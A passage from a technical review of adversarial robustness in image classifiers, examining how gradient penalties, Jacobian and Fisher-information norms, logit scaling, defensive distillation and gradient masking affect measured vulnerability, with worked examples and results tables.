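| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 8.0 |
| Adversarial, 8 grey levels | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 16.3 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 20.3 |

The size of the gradient at clean images correctly ranks these networks by fooling distance, except for one close pair. The sizes of the changes also agree fairly well, since the stronger penalty made the gradient 8.7 times smaller and the fooling distance 6.8 times longer. The penalty also reduced the linearisation error about 90-fold, so it did much more than flatten the network at isolated points. The finite step used in training may have helped reduce this error, because the gradient estimate includes some of it. Because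 the gradient and the linearisation error fell together, the comparison cannot separate their effects on the fooling distance.

The penalty was less successful against L-infinity attacks. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels, the best CIFAR-10 network trained with a gradient penalty misclassified 58.7% of images, compared with 46.0% for a network adversarially trained at that budget. Finlay and Oberman describe the difference as about 5%, which matches only their comparison with the network adversarially trained at 2 grey levels. On ImageNet, the penalized network's top five predictions missed the correct class for 95.9% of attacked images, only slightly better than the undefended network's 98.9%. That network was trained with an L2 penalty, which is not the natural choice against an L-infinity attack.

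#### Results on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, obtained much better results on ImageNet. They took a trained Swin transformer, a vision network with smooth activation functions, and continued training it with a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. They scaled the norm by the attack budget, 4 grey levels, divided by 0.225, the standard deviation used in preprocessing. The scaled norm is the first-order increase in loss under an attack of that size. Training used no adversarial images.

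| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | 1 grey level (%) | 2 grey levels (%) | 4 grey levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

The last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack. Against perturbations of up to 4 grey levels, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as long per batch. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and perturbations of up to 8 grey levels, its robust accuracy was 39.6%, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training.

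Gradient masking is a concern when a penalty acts directly on gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, which raised the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network were also less effective than those computed on the penalised network itself. Both results suggest that the penalised network's gradients were useful to the attacker.

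#### Smooth activation functions

The gradient penalty's success depended heavily on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with ReLU and with two smooth alternatives, GELU and SiLU, using either the gradient penalty or adversarial training. With the penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4 grey levels was 6.8% for ReLU, 30.0% for GELU and 30.6% for SiLU. With adversarial training it was 31.6%, 32.6% and 33.4%, so smoothness mattered much less.

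They argue that the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the kinks, so an optimiser trying to reduce the gradient norm may not make progress. Smoothness may also link the gradient at an image to the gradients nearby, so that a penalty applied at the image reduces those too. With the penalty, the ReLU network's clean accuracy was only 16.9%, so its training had largely failed. The comparison therefore shows only that a strong penalty is difficult to use with ReLU units. A small gradient may still protect a ReLU network, and the ReLU networks of Finlay and Oberman gained substantial robustness on CIFAR-10.

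*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* reports the best robust accuracy when the largest second derivative of the activation function is between 4 and 10, and worse results on either side, so a smoother activation function is not always better. The experiments used adversarial training, and the analysis concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. They support moderate smoothness in general but do not identify the best activation function for a gradient penalty.

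#### Equal gradients, different robustness

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report almost the same gradient and Hessian norms at clean images for two robust Swin transformers, one trained with a gradient penalty and the other with adversarial training. The L2 gradient norm averages 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. The spectral norm of the Hessian averages 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million for the ordinary network. Neither measure predicts the 4.5-point gap in robust accuracy between the two robust networks.

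The difference between the gradient penalty and adversarial training appears away from the images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured it with Rocamora and colleagues' local linearity error, which *SORA* (2026) describes as theoretically linked to the curvature of the loss. The error is the squared difference between the actual loss at a point between two random points within the budget and the loss predicted there by linear interpolation. The average error was 0.0036 for the ordinary network, 0.000019 with the gradient penalty and 0.000008 with adversarial training. The penalty removed most of the nonlinearity but left more than twice as much as adversarial training did. A few images strongly affect these averages, but the mean logarithms give the same order.

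The results were similar along the path from clean images towards attacked ones. The gradient norm rose in both robust networks, but faster in the one trained with the penalty. That network's curvature also increased sharply just outside the clean images. A measurement taken only at the clean images cannot detect these changes, however precise it is.

Johnson and Rim found a similar limit on MNIST with a penalty that uses directions computed from the pattern of active units. Their networks matched those trained with 40-step PGD for L2 perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's L2 norm, and those trained with three-step PGD up to 2%. For a typical MNIST digit, these limits correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 1.0 and 1.7 grey levels. Beyond these limits their networks did worse, which Johnson and Rim attribute to the local nature of the information the penalty uses.

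### The right order but the wrong size

Ranking networks by the size of their response requires much less accuracy than predicting that size. If the linear approximation overstated every network's response by a factor of ten, the Jacobian norm would still rank the networks correctly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks with the same gradient norm were about equally vulnerable at a distance of 1.3 grey levels, where the linear prediction for a typical ImageNet encoder has already failed.

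More precisely, write N for a network's Frobenius norm and r for its size ratio at the distance of interest. The root-mean-square response to random perturbations of that size is proportional to √r·N. If network A has the larger norm, it also has the larger response as long as

$$\frac{N_A}{N_B} > \sqrt{\frac{r_B}{r_A}}$$

A large difference in norm can therefore survive a large error in the linear approximation, while a small difference may not.

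In the ResNet-50s, going from no adversarial training to the largest L2 budget reduced the norm about 41-fold. But the peak size ratio rose from 2.6 to 658, and the square root of that increase is about 16, so the response per unit of perturbation at each network's own peak fell only about 2.6-fold. The norm is lower for the less responsive network, as it should be, but it overstates the difference by a factor of about 16. This calculation is rough because it combines medians and the two peaks occur at different distances. The embeddings may also differ in overall scale, which would change the norms without changing any predictions.

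The Jacobian norm could rank two networks in the wrong order if their norms differ by less than a factor of about 2.5, even when predicting only their responses to random noise. This factor comes from the seven encoders trained without adversarial examples, for which the square root of the peak size ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.8. The ranking is less certain for adversarial attacks, because they follow directions in which the error can be much larger and their success also depends on the margin.

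## How confidence and output scale distort the norm

Even if every network were linear out to its decision boundaries, the Jacobian norm could still rank networks in the wrong order of adversarial vulnerability, because the norm depends on the scale of the outputs, while the predicted class depends only on which output is largest. Differentiating the softmax probabilities instead of the logits does not solve this, because that norm shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

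### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying the weights and biases of a trained network's last layer by a positive number k multiplies every logit and its derivatives by k, so the norm changes from ‖J‖_F to k‖J‖_F. But the largest logit is still the largest, so the network predicts the same class for every image. The same perturbations therefore fool both the original and the rescaled network, and every fooling distance stays the same.

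The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary with a rival class c agrees, because k cancels:

$$D_c = \frac{k\,(z_y - z_c)}{k\,\|J_y - J_c\|_2} = \frac{z_y - z_c}{\|J_y - J_c\|_2}$$

Readers cannot detect a difference in scale from a table of norms and clean accuracies, like the one Hoffman and colleagues published, because clean accuracy does not depend on k either. The cross-entropy loss on test images does depend on k, so it would be useful to report it beside the norm.

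### Softmax and confidence

Raising the logit of class a slightly raises that class's probability at a rate of p_a(1 − p_a) and lowers the probability of each other class b at a rate of p_a p_b. These rates form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the probabilities is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\,J$$

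If the most likely class has probability 1 − q, every entry of the matrix in brackets has absolute value at most q. As confidence approaches 100%, q approaches zero, and so does the probability Jacobian for any fixed J, however large.

With two classes, the norm of the probability Jacobian is √2·p(1 − p)‖J₁ − J₂‖₂. The table shows what happens when k = 5 for the earlier toy Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), now with logits of 3 and 1 and therefore a margin of 2.

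| Quantity | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2 | 10 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.881 | 0.99995 |
| Norm of the logit Jacobian | 7.07 | 35.4 |
| Norm of the probability Jacobian | 0.757 | 0.0016 |
| L2 distance to the boundary | 0.392 | 0.392 |

The logit norm rises fivefold, but p(1 − p) falls about 2,300-fold, from 0.105 to 0.000045, so the probability norm falls about 460-fold. The rescaled network therefore looks much less stable by the logit norm and much more stable by the probability norm, although the decision boundary has not moved. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also falls, by a factor of 525, so the close relation that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between that gradient and vulnerability cannot hold across networks that differ mainly in logit scale.

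The effect also matters for training. On a correctly classified image, scaling up the logits lowers the ordinary loss but raises a penalty on the logit Jacobian. A penalty on the probability Jacobian, as in the MathWorks example, does not discourage this scaling once the network is confident. With two classes, scaling up the logits lowers this penalty whenever the margin is above about 1.5, so the network can reduce both terms of its training objective without moving the decision boundary.

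Novak and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how the probability norm varies between images. They assume that the logits' gradients have similar lengths across classes and images, and their algebra also treats those gradients as perpendicular. The length of the correct class's row in the probability Jacobian then lies between

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{n-1}M}\;p_y(1-p_y) \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{2M}\;p_y(1-p_y)$$

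where n is the number of classes and M is the mean squared norm of the logit Jacobian divided by n. For ten classes, the upper limit is only 1.3 times the lower one. They checked these limits on 1,000 test images with a CIFAR-10 network and found that the row's length followed the loss closely.

If the assumptions hold, nearly all the variation in the norm between images comes from confidence. The expression p_y(1 − p_y) is largest when the correct class has a probability of one half, and it has the same value at 0.001 as at 0.999. A confident mistake can therefore have as small a norm as a confident correct answer, which explains why Novak and colleagues found misclassified images with extremely small norms. It also suggests why the average probability norm predicted test accuracy. The average is large when the network's confidence is low on many images, and a network tends to make more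 mistakes on those.

### What sets the scale

On images that a network already classifies correctly, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logit scale k grows, so ordinary training tends to enlarge the logits until something limits them. Regularisers differ in how strongly they limit this growth.

Weight decay shrinks the weights in every layer. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases or normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by a factor a multiplies the logits and their derivatives by a^L, so a small change in the weights can cause a large change in the norm. Weight decay lowered the norm of DDNet, the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network of Hoffman and colleagues, about fourfold. If the scaling rule applied to this network, shrinking the weights in every layer by 18% would have produced the whole reduction without changing any predictions. The share actually due to scaling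 is unknown without the logits, but the calculation shows that the norm could fall this far with little or no change in robustness.

Label smoothing limits the margin directly by lowering the target probability of the correct class and sharing the difference among all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss on an image is then lowest when the correct logit leads every other by ln 91 (about 4.5), whereas with ordinary labels the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. A network trained with label smoothing should therefore tend to have a smaller logit norm and a larger probability norm than one trained on ordinary labels, even if the two are equally easy to fool.

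Temperature is the simplest way to change the scale. Dividing the logits by a temperature T before softmax is the same as setting k = 1/T. A network trained at a high temperature learns larger logits to compensate, so its predictions become extremely confident when it is run at a temperature of 1. Defensive distillation relied on this effect, and its failure shows that small gradients can make both attacks and the Jacobian norm unreliable measures of robustness.

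### Defensive distillation

In exact arithmetic, rescaling the outputs leaves the network just as vulnerable as before, and a well-designed attack will show this. Gradient masking is a more serious problem because an attack that relies on derivatives may fail for the same reason that the norm is small, and the two results then appear to support each other.

Defensive distillation first trains a "teacher" network with its logits divided by a temperature T. The distilled network then trains at the same temperature, with the teacher's probabilities as its labels, and classifies new images at a temperature of 1. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that this reduced an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%, and attributed the gain to gradients shrinking by a factor of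 10³⁰. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the method also protected against FGSM.

A reduction by a factor of 10³⁰ is a warning sign because softmax can produce it without any change in the decision boundary. A logit margin of 70 makes p(1 − p) about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found logits of roughly the size required. On MNIST, the absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

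After they allowed for this change of scale and made two smaller adjustments, their attack against the distilled network succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average. Because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, the comparison does not show that distillation made the network weaker, but it provides no evidence of the reported protection. If distillation had only rescaled the logits, the logit norm would have been 83 times larger and the probability norm close to zero, and neither would have shown that the two networks were about equally vulnerable.

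Besides softmax saturation, the original attack had another reason for failing. Its published form used derivatives of the logits, which do not saturate, but it treated a change in any logit as equally important. Carlini and Wagner point out that raising a logit from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the probabilities, whereas lowering the largest logit from 10 to 0 has a very large effect. The Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian has the same weakness, because it gives the sensitivity of a class with no chance of being predicted as much weight as that of the second most likely class.

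*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant. Hoffman and colleagues found that their own distilled network was fragile when they attacked it at its training temperature, and they relate distillation's apparent robustness to limited numerical precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability p within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, so the computed value of p(1 − p) is zero. This happens at a margin of about 17.

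Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that language models can also appear robust merely because their confidence is badly wrong, whether by design or by accident. Adjusting the temperature at test time revealed that the robustness was false, and they recommend this as a routine check. They also found that scaling the temperature during training can improve genuine robustness. Changing the temperature after training alters only the scale of the outputs, but changing it during training alters which examples influence the weights most.

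### Small gradients as a defence

Other defences failed in a similar way. Finlay and Oberman write that several methods were motivated by the idea that "gradients should be small", and that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) later found these methods to suffer from obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. Researchers now regard any defence based on small gradients with "a healthy dose of skepticism", according to Finlay and Oberman, who argue that anyone proposing one should also evaluate it with attacks that do not use gradients, and with theoretical guarantees where possible.

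This history is a reason to be cautious about a small Jacobian norm, because a small norm can have several causes and the norm alone is not enough to tell them apart. It does not discredit Jacobian regularisation, however. Networks trained with gradient penalties have kept much of their robustness under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating gradient masking as a matter of degree and measuring it, much as validation accuracy is used to measure overfitting. Researchers who suspect that a network masks its gradients usually have to design a stronger attack for it, which is slow and often difficult. With a reliable metric, they could compare networks without designing new attacks. The Jacobian norm cannot be that metric, because masking and real stability can both make it small.

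### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training can produce masking unintentionally. A network trained on FGSM examples at first becomes robust to stronger attacks as well. At some point, catastrophic overfitting occurs: its accuracy under multi-step attacks such as PGD collapses, while its accuracy under FGSM, as *SORA* describes, rises rapidly. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) adds that clean accuracy remains high throughout, so the usual measure of a classifier's quality does not reveal the collapse.

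In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 grey levels. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a repeat with more frequent measurements, it fell from 44% to 11% over 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the single-step training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack no longer pointed towards perturbations that fooled the network.

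Checking a favourable stability score with a weak attack would have wrongly confirmed it. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while the network was almost defenceless against the ten-step version.

Pan suggests that growing logits contribute to the masking. If the last layer changes in a way that increases margins but leaves every prediction the same, the gradient of the loss decays exponentially, and an attack with few steps can stall where the loss is nearly flat. This may explain why weak attacks fail. But uniform growth of the logits leaves every fooling distance unchanged, so it cannot explain why the network became so much easier to fool with PGD. The network's decision boundaries must also have moved closer to the images. The loss surface around the images probably became much less linear too, as Qin and colleagues found in networks trained with only one or two attack steps.

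Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that those with smaller margins before the collapse tended to become vulnerable earlier. The order was partly the same in an independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48. The margin therefore helps to identify the most vulnerable images within one network, even though its absolute size means little when comparing networks.

Remedies include starting each FGSM step from a random point near the image. Pan instead keeps a running average of the weights and restores the averaged weights whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD drops on validation images. Combined with a modified training loss, this prevented the collapse in all the runs. The safeguard uses an attack because none of the once-per-epoch statistics Pan tried consistently predicted the collapse.

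### Dividing the margin by its gradient

The simplest correction for logit scale is to divide the margin by the length of its own gradient. This gives the linear distance to the boundary, sometimes called linearised robustness. It requires no labels if the predicted class is used in place of the correct one, and computing the Frobenius norm exactly already produces all the necessary gradients. In the worked example it is 0.392 at both scales.

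The ratio must use logits rather than probabilities. Dividing the difference between the two probabilities by the length of its gradient estimates the distance to the decision boundary as 0.71 at k = 1 and about 430 at k = 5, but no two images in this two-pixel example can be more than 1.41 apart. Softmax flattens near certainty, so a linear extrapolation from there can put the boundary much too far away.

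Finlay and Oberman use a similar argument to explain why distillation failed. Their bound divides the gap between the outputs by an upper limit on the network's derivatives, so shrinking the derivatives does not help if the gap shrinks too. As they say, the bound approaches zero at very low temperatures, because the probabilities jump almost instantly at the decision boundary and the largest derivative grows without limit. They say it also approaches zero at very high temperatures, but there the gap and the derivatives shrink in proportion, so the bound approaches the value it would have for the logits.

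Cross-Lipschitz measures ignore changes that shift all the logits equally, but they are still proportional to k. In the example, the length of J₁ − J₂ rises from 5.1 to 25.5. These measures work as training penalties because the ordinary loss increases when the margin shrinks. But using them to compare networks requires dividing by the margin, as it does with the Frobenius norm.

When summarizing the ratio over a test set, the median is safer than the mean, because an image with a nearly zero gradient can have an enormous ratio and dominate the mean. This can happen whether the image is far from the boundary or the network masks its gradients. Dividing by the margin's gradient also does not account for curvature, so the ratio describes the network only close to each image.

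### The dispute over CLEVER

The CLEVER score (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) tries to account for the surrounding region. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, define it for a rival class c as

$$\min\!\left(\frac{z_y - z_c}{L},\; R\right)$$

where L is the largest gradient norm of the gap z_y − z_c within a distance R of the image. With the true value of L, this is a guaranteed lower bound on the distance an attack must cover to reach class c. But L is usually impossible to compute for a large network. CLEVER samples the gradient at many random points in the region and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest value from the sample.

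Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing it. Suppose a vulnerable network first rounds every pixel to one of a fixed set of levels. The output is then constant between the steps, so nearly every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER greatly overestimates the network's robustness. Replacing each jump with a very narrow ramp makes the function continuous, as the theory requires, but random samples will still almost always miss the ramps.

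The same construction makes the Jacobian norm misleading even more easily. If the network rounds each pixel to the nearest grey level, its predictions on 8-bit images do not change, but its Jacobian at every such image is zero. Attacks that change pixels by whole grey levels still work as well as before.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who can see inside the network. It uses logits, which avoids softmax saturation, and its random samples are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients around the image. When computing derivatives, the designer can treat rounding and similar operations as though they left the image unchanged. Weng and colleagues tested this correction on 100 images with a DenseNet trained on ImageNet. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with colours reduced to 3 bits and 0.115 with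 JPEG compression. The corrected score therefore did not falsely indicate that either transformation made the network more robust.

This answers the objection for masking that the designer knows about, but not Goodfellow's concern about silent failures, in which rounding errors or saturated units inside the network remove the gradient without warning. In the DenseNet experiment, the average score was 0.142, below the 0.206 that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on the original network, as it should be for a lower bound. On a smaller CIFAR network, the score was 0.024 and the attack needed 0.101. These comparisons are reassuring, but an average below an attack's result does not prove that the score is a valid bound for every image.

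### The Fisher information metric

Zhang and colleagues propose a score that uses confidence deliberately. Their Fisher information matrix measures how quickly the whole probability distribution changes as the image changes:

$$F = \sum_c p_c\,(\nabla_x \log p_c)(\nabla_x \log p_c)^\top = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much a distribution has changed. For a small perturbation ε, the divergence between the old and new probabilities is approximately ½εᵀFε. The spectral norm ‖F‖₂ therefore measures the largest change that a small perturbation of a given length can cause. Zhang and colleagues average ‖F‖₂ over images to score vulnerability and average 1/‖F‖₂ to score robustness.

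For a ReLU network, F is the same matrix as the input Hessian of the cross-entropy loss. If Jung and colleagues computed the Hessian they describe, their study of 6,466 architectures also tested the Fisher metric, on a much larger scale than the test published with the metric. The measure did poorly in their study at large budgets.

Zhang and colleagues relate the metric to the Jacobian through the bound

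$$\|F\|_2 \le \max_c\, p_c(1-p_c)\,\|J\|_2^2$$

The proof in the paper's appendix has an additional factor of 2 on the right, which is necessary. If two classes have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), then ‖F‖₂ is 4p(1 − p), but the bound without the factor would be only 2p(1 − p). Since the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm, the corrected bound also holds with the Frobenius norm on the right.

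#### Confidence and stability

Zhang and colleagues take high confidence to mark "a stable and robust region" because F is small there. The worked example shows that this does not always hold. With two classes, ‖F‖₂ equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of the margin's gradient. When the output scale k rises from 1 to 5, ‖F‖₂ falls from 2.73 to 0.030 and its reciprocal rises from 0.37 to 34. By this metric the network appears 93 times as robust, although every adversarial perturbation still works.

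It can also reverse a ranking. For a confident network, their appendix gives the approximation

$$\|F\|_2 \approx e^{-m}\,\|\nabla m\|_2^2$$

where m is the margin. Compare a network with a margin of 10 and a gradient of length 25 to one with a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 4. The distances to the boundary are 0.4 and 1.0, so the less confident network is 2.5 times as hard to fool. But its ‖F‖₂ is about 0.28, ten times the other network's 0.028. The exponential gives confidence far more weight than it has in the actual distance.

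Their interpretation is more reasonable when comparing images on a single network. If the gradients have similar lengths, an image with a larger margin is both more confidently classified and further from the boundary.

#### The reported results

The paper describes a strong correlation between the norm and adversarial vulnerability, but its comparisons with attacks only rank a few networks. The table covers four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The attack columns give the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after each attack. PGD used 20 steps and a budget of 8 grey levels.

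| Network | Lipschitz estimate | Mean ‖F‖₂ | Mean 1/‖F‖₂ | Carlini-Wagner (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.47 | 2.18 | 5.2 | 54.6 | 94.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0 | 89.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4 | 97.0 |
| VGG-16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3 | 56.0 |

The mean of ‖F‖₂ orders five of the six pairs of networks correctly for the Carlini-Wagner attack (τ = 0.67) and four for PGD (τ = 0.33). The mean of 1/‖F‖₂ matches the Carlini-Wagner ranking exactly and gets one pair wrong for PGD. With only four networks, a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of matching a given ranking, so these results are weak evidence, especially with several scores and attacks to compare.

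The Lipschitz estimate is the paper's closest comparison with the Jacobian norm, because it uses the gradient at each image. It ranks the four networks in the same order as the mean of ‖F‖₂, so weighting by confidence did not change the ranking. The paper reports correlation coefficients only between 1/‖F‖₂ and a robustness score based on the Lipschitz estimate, across images. They range from 0.80 to 0.90, or from 0.82 to 0.95 as rank correlations. The correlations are evidence that the metric agrees with a gradient norm, but not that it predicts attacks.

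However, the Lipschitz estimate probably does not measure the logit Jacobian in the same units. The factor 2p(1 − p) is at most one half, so a mean ‖F‖₂ of 2.18 requires a mean squared Jacobian norm of at least 4.4, but the reported Lipschitz estimate averages only 0.47. Both figures could be right only if a few images had extremely large norms.

Zhang and colleagues also compare a ResNet-18 before and after adversarial training. The mean of ‖F‖₂ fell by 66% and the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate fell by 68%, which they present as support for the metric. But F is quadratic in the Jacobian, and the Lipschitz estimate fell by 42%, from 0.50 to 0.29. Squaring the ratio 0.29/0.50 gives a fall of 66%, so the fall in ‖F‖₂ can be explained without any contribution from confidence.

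The two ways of averaging sometimes rank models differently. In the table, the ViT looks more robust than the ResNet by the mean of ‖F‖₂ but less robust by the mean of 1/‖F‖₂. For VGG-16, the reciprocal of the mean is about 11, but the mean of the reciprocals is nearly 98,000, so a few images with almost no Fisher information must dominate the second figure. Zhang and colleagues attribute similarly extreme values on MNIST partly to very high-confidence outputs.

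They describe the metric as a diagnostic tool to use alongside attacks. It would be more informative for comparing networks if each network's temperature were first fitted to minimize cross-entropy loss on held-out data. Two networks whose logits differ only by a factor k would then have the same probabilities, and therefore the same F and probability Jacobian. Fitting the temperature requires labels, and it removes only a uniform difference in scale, not gradient masking.
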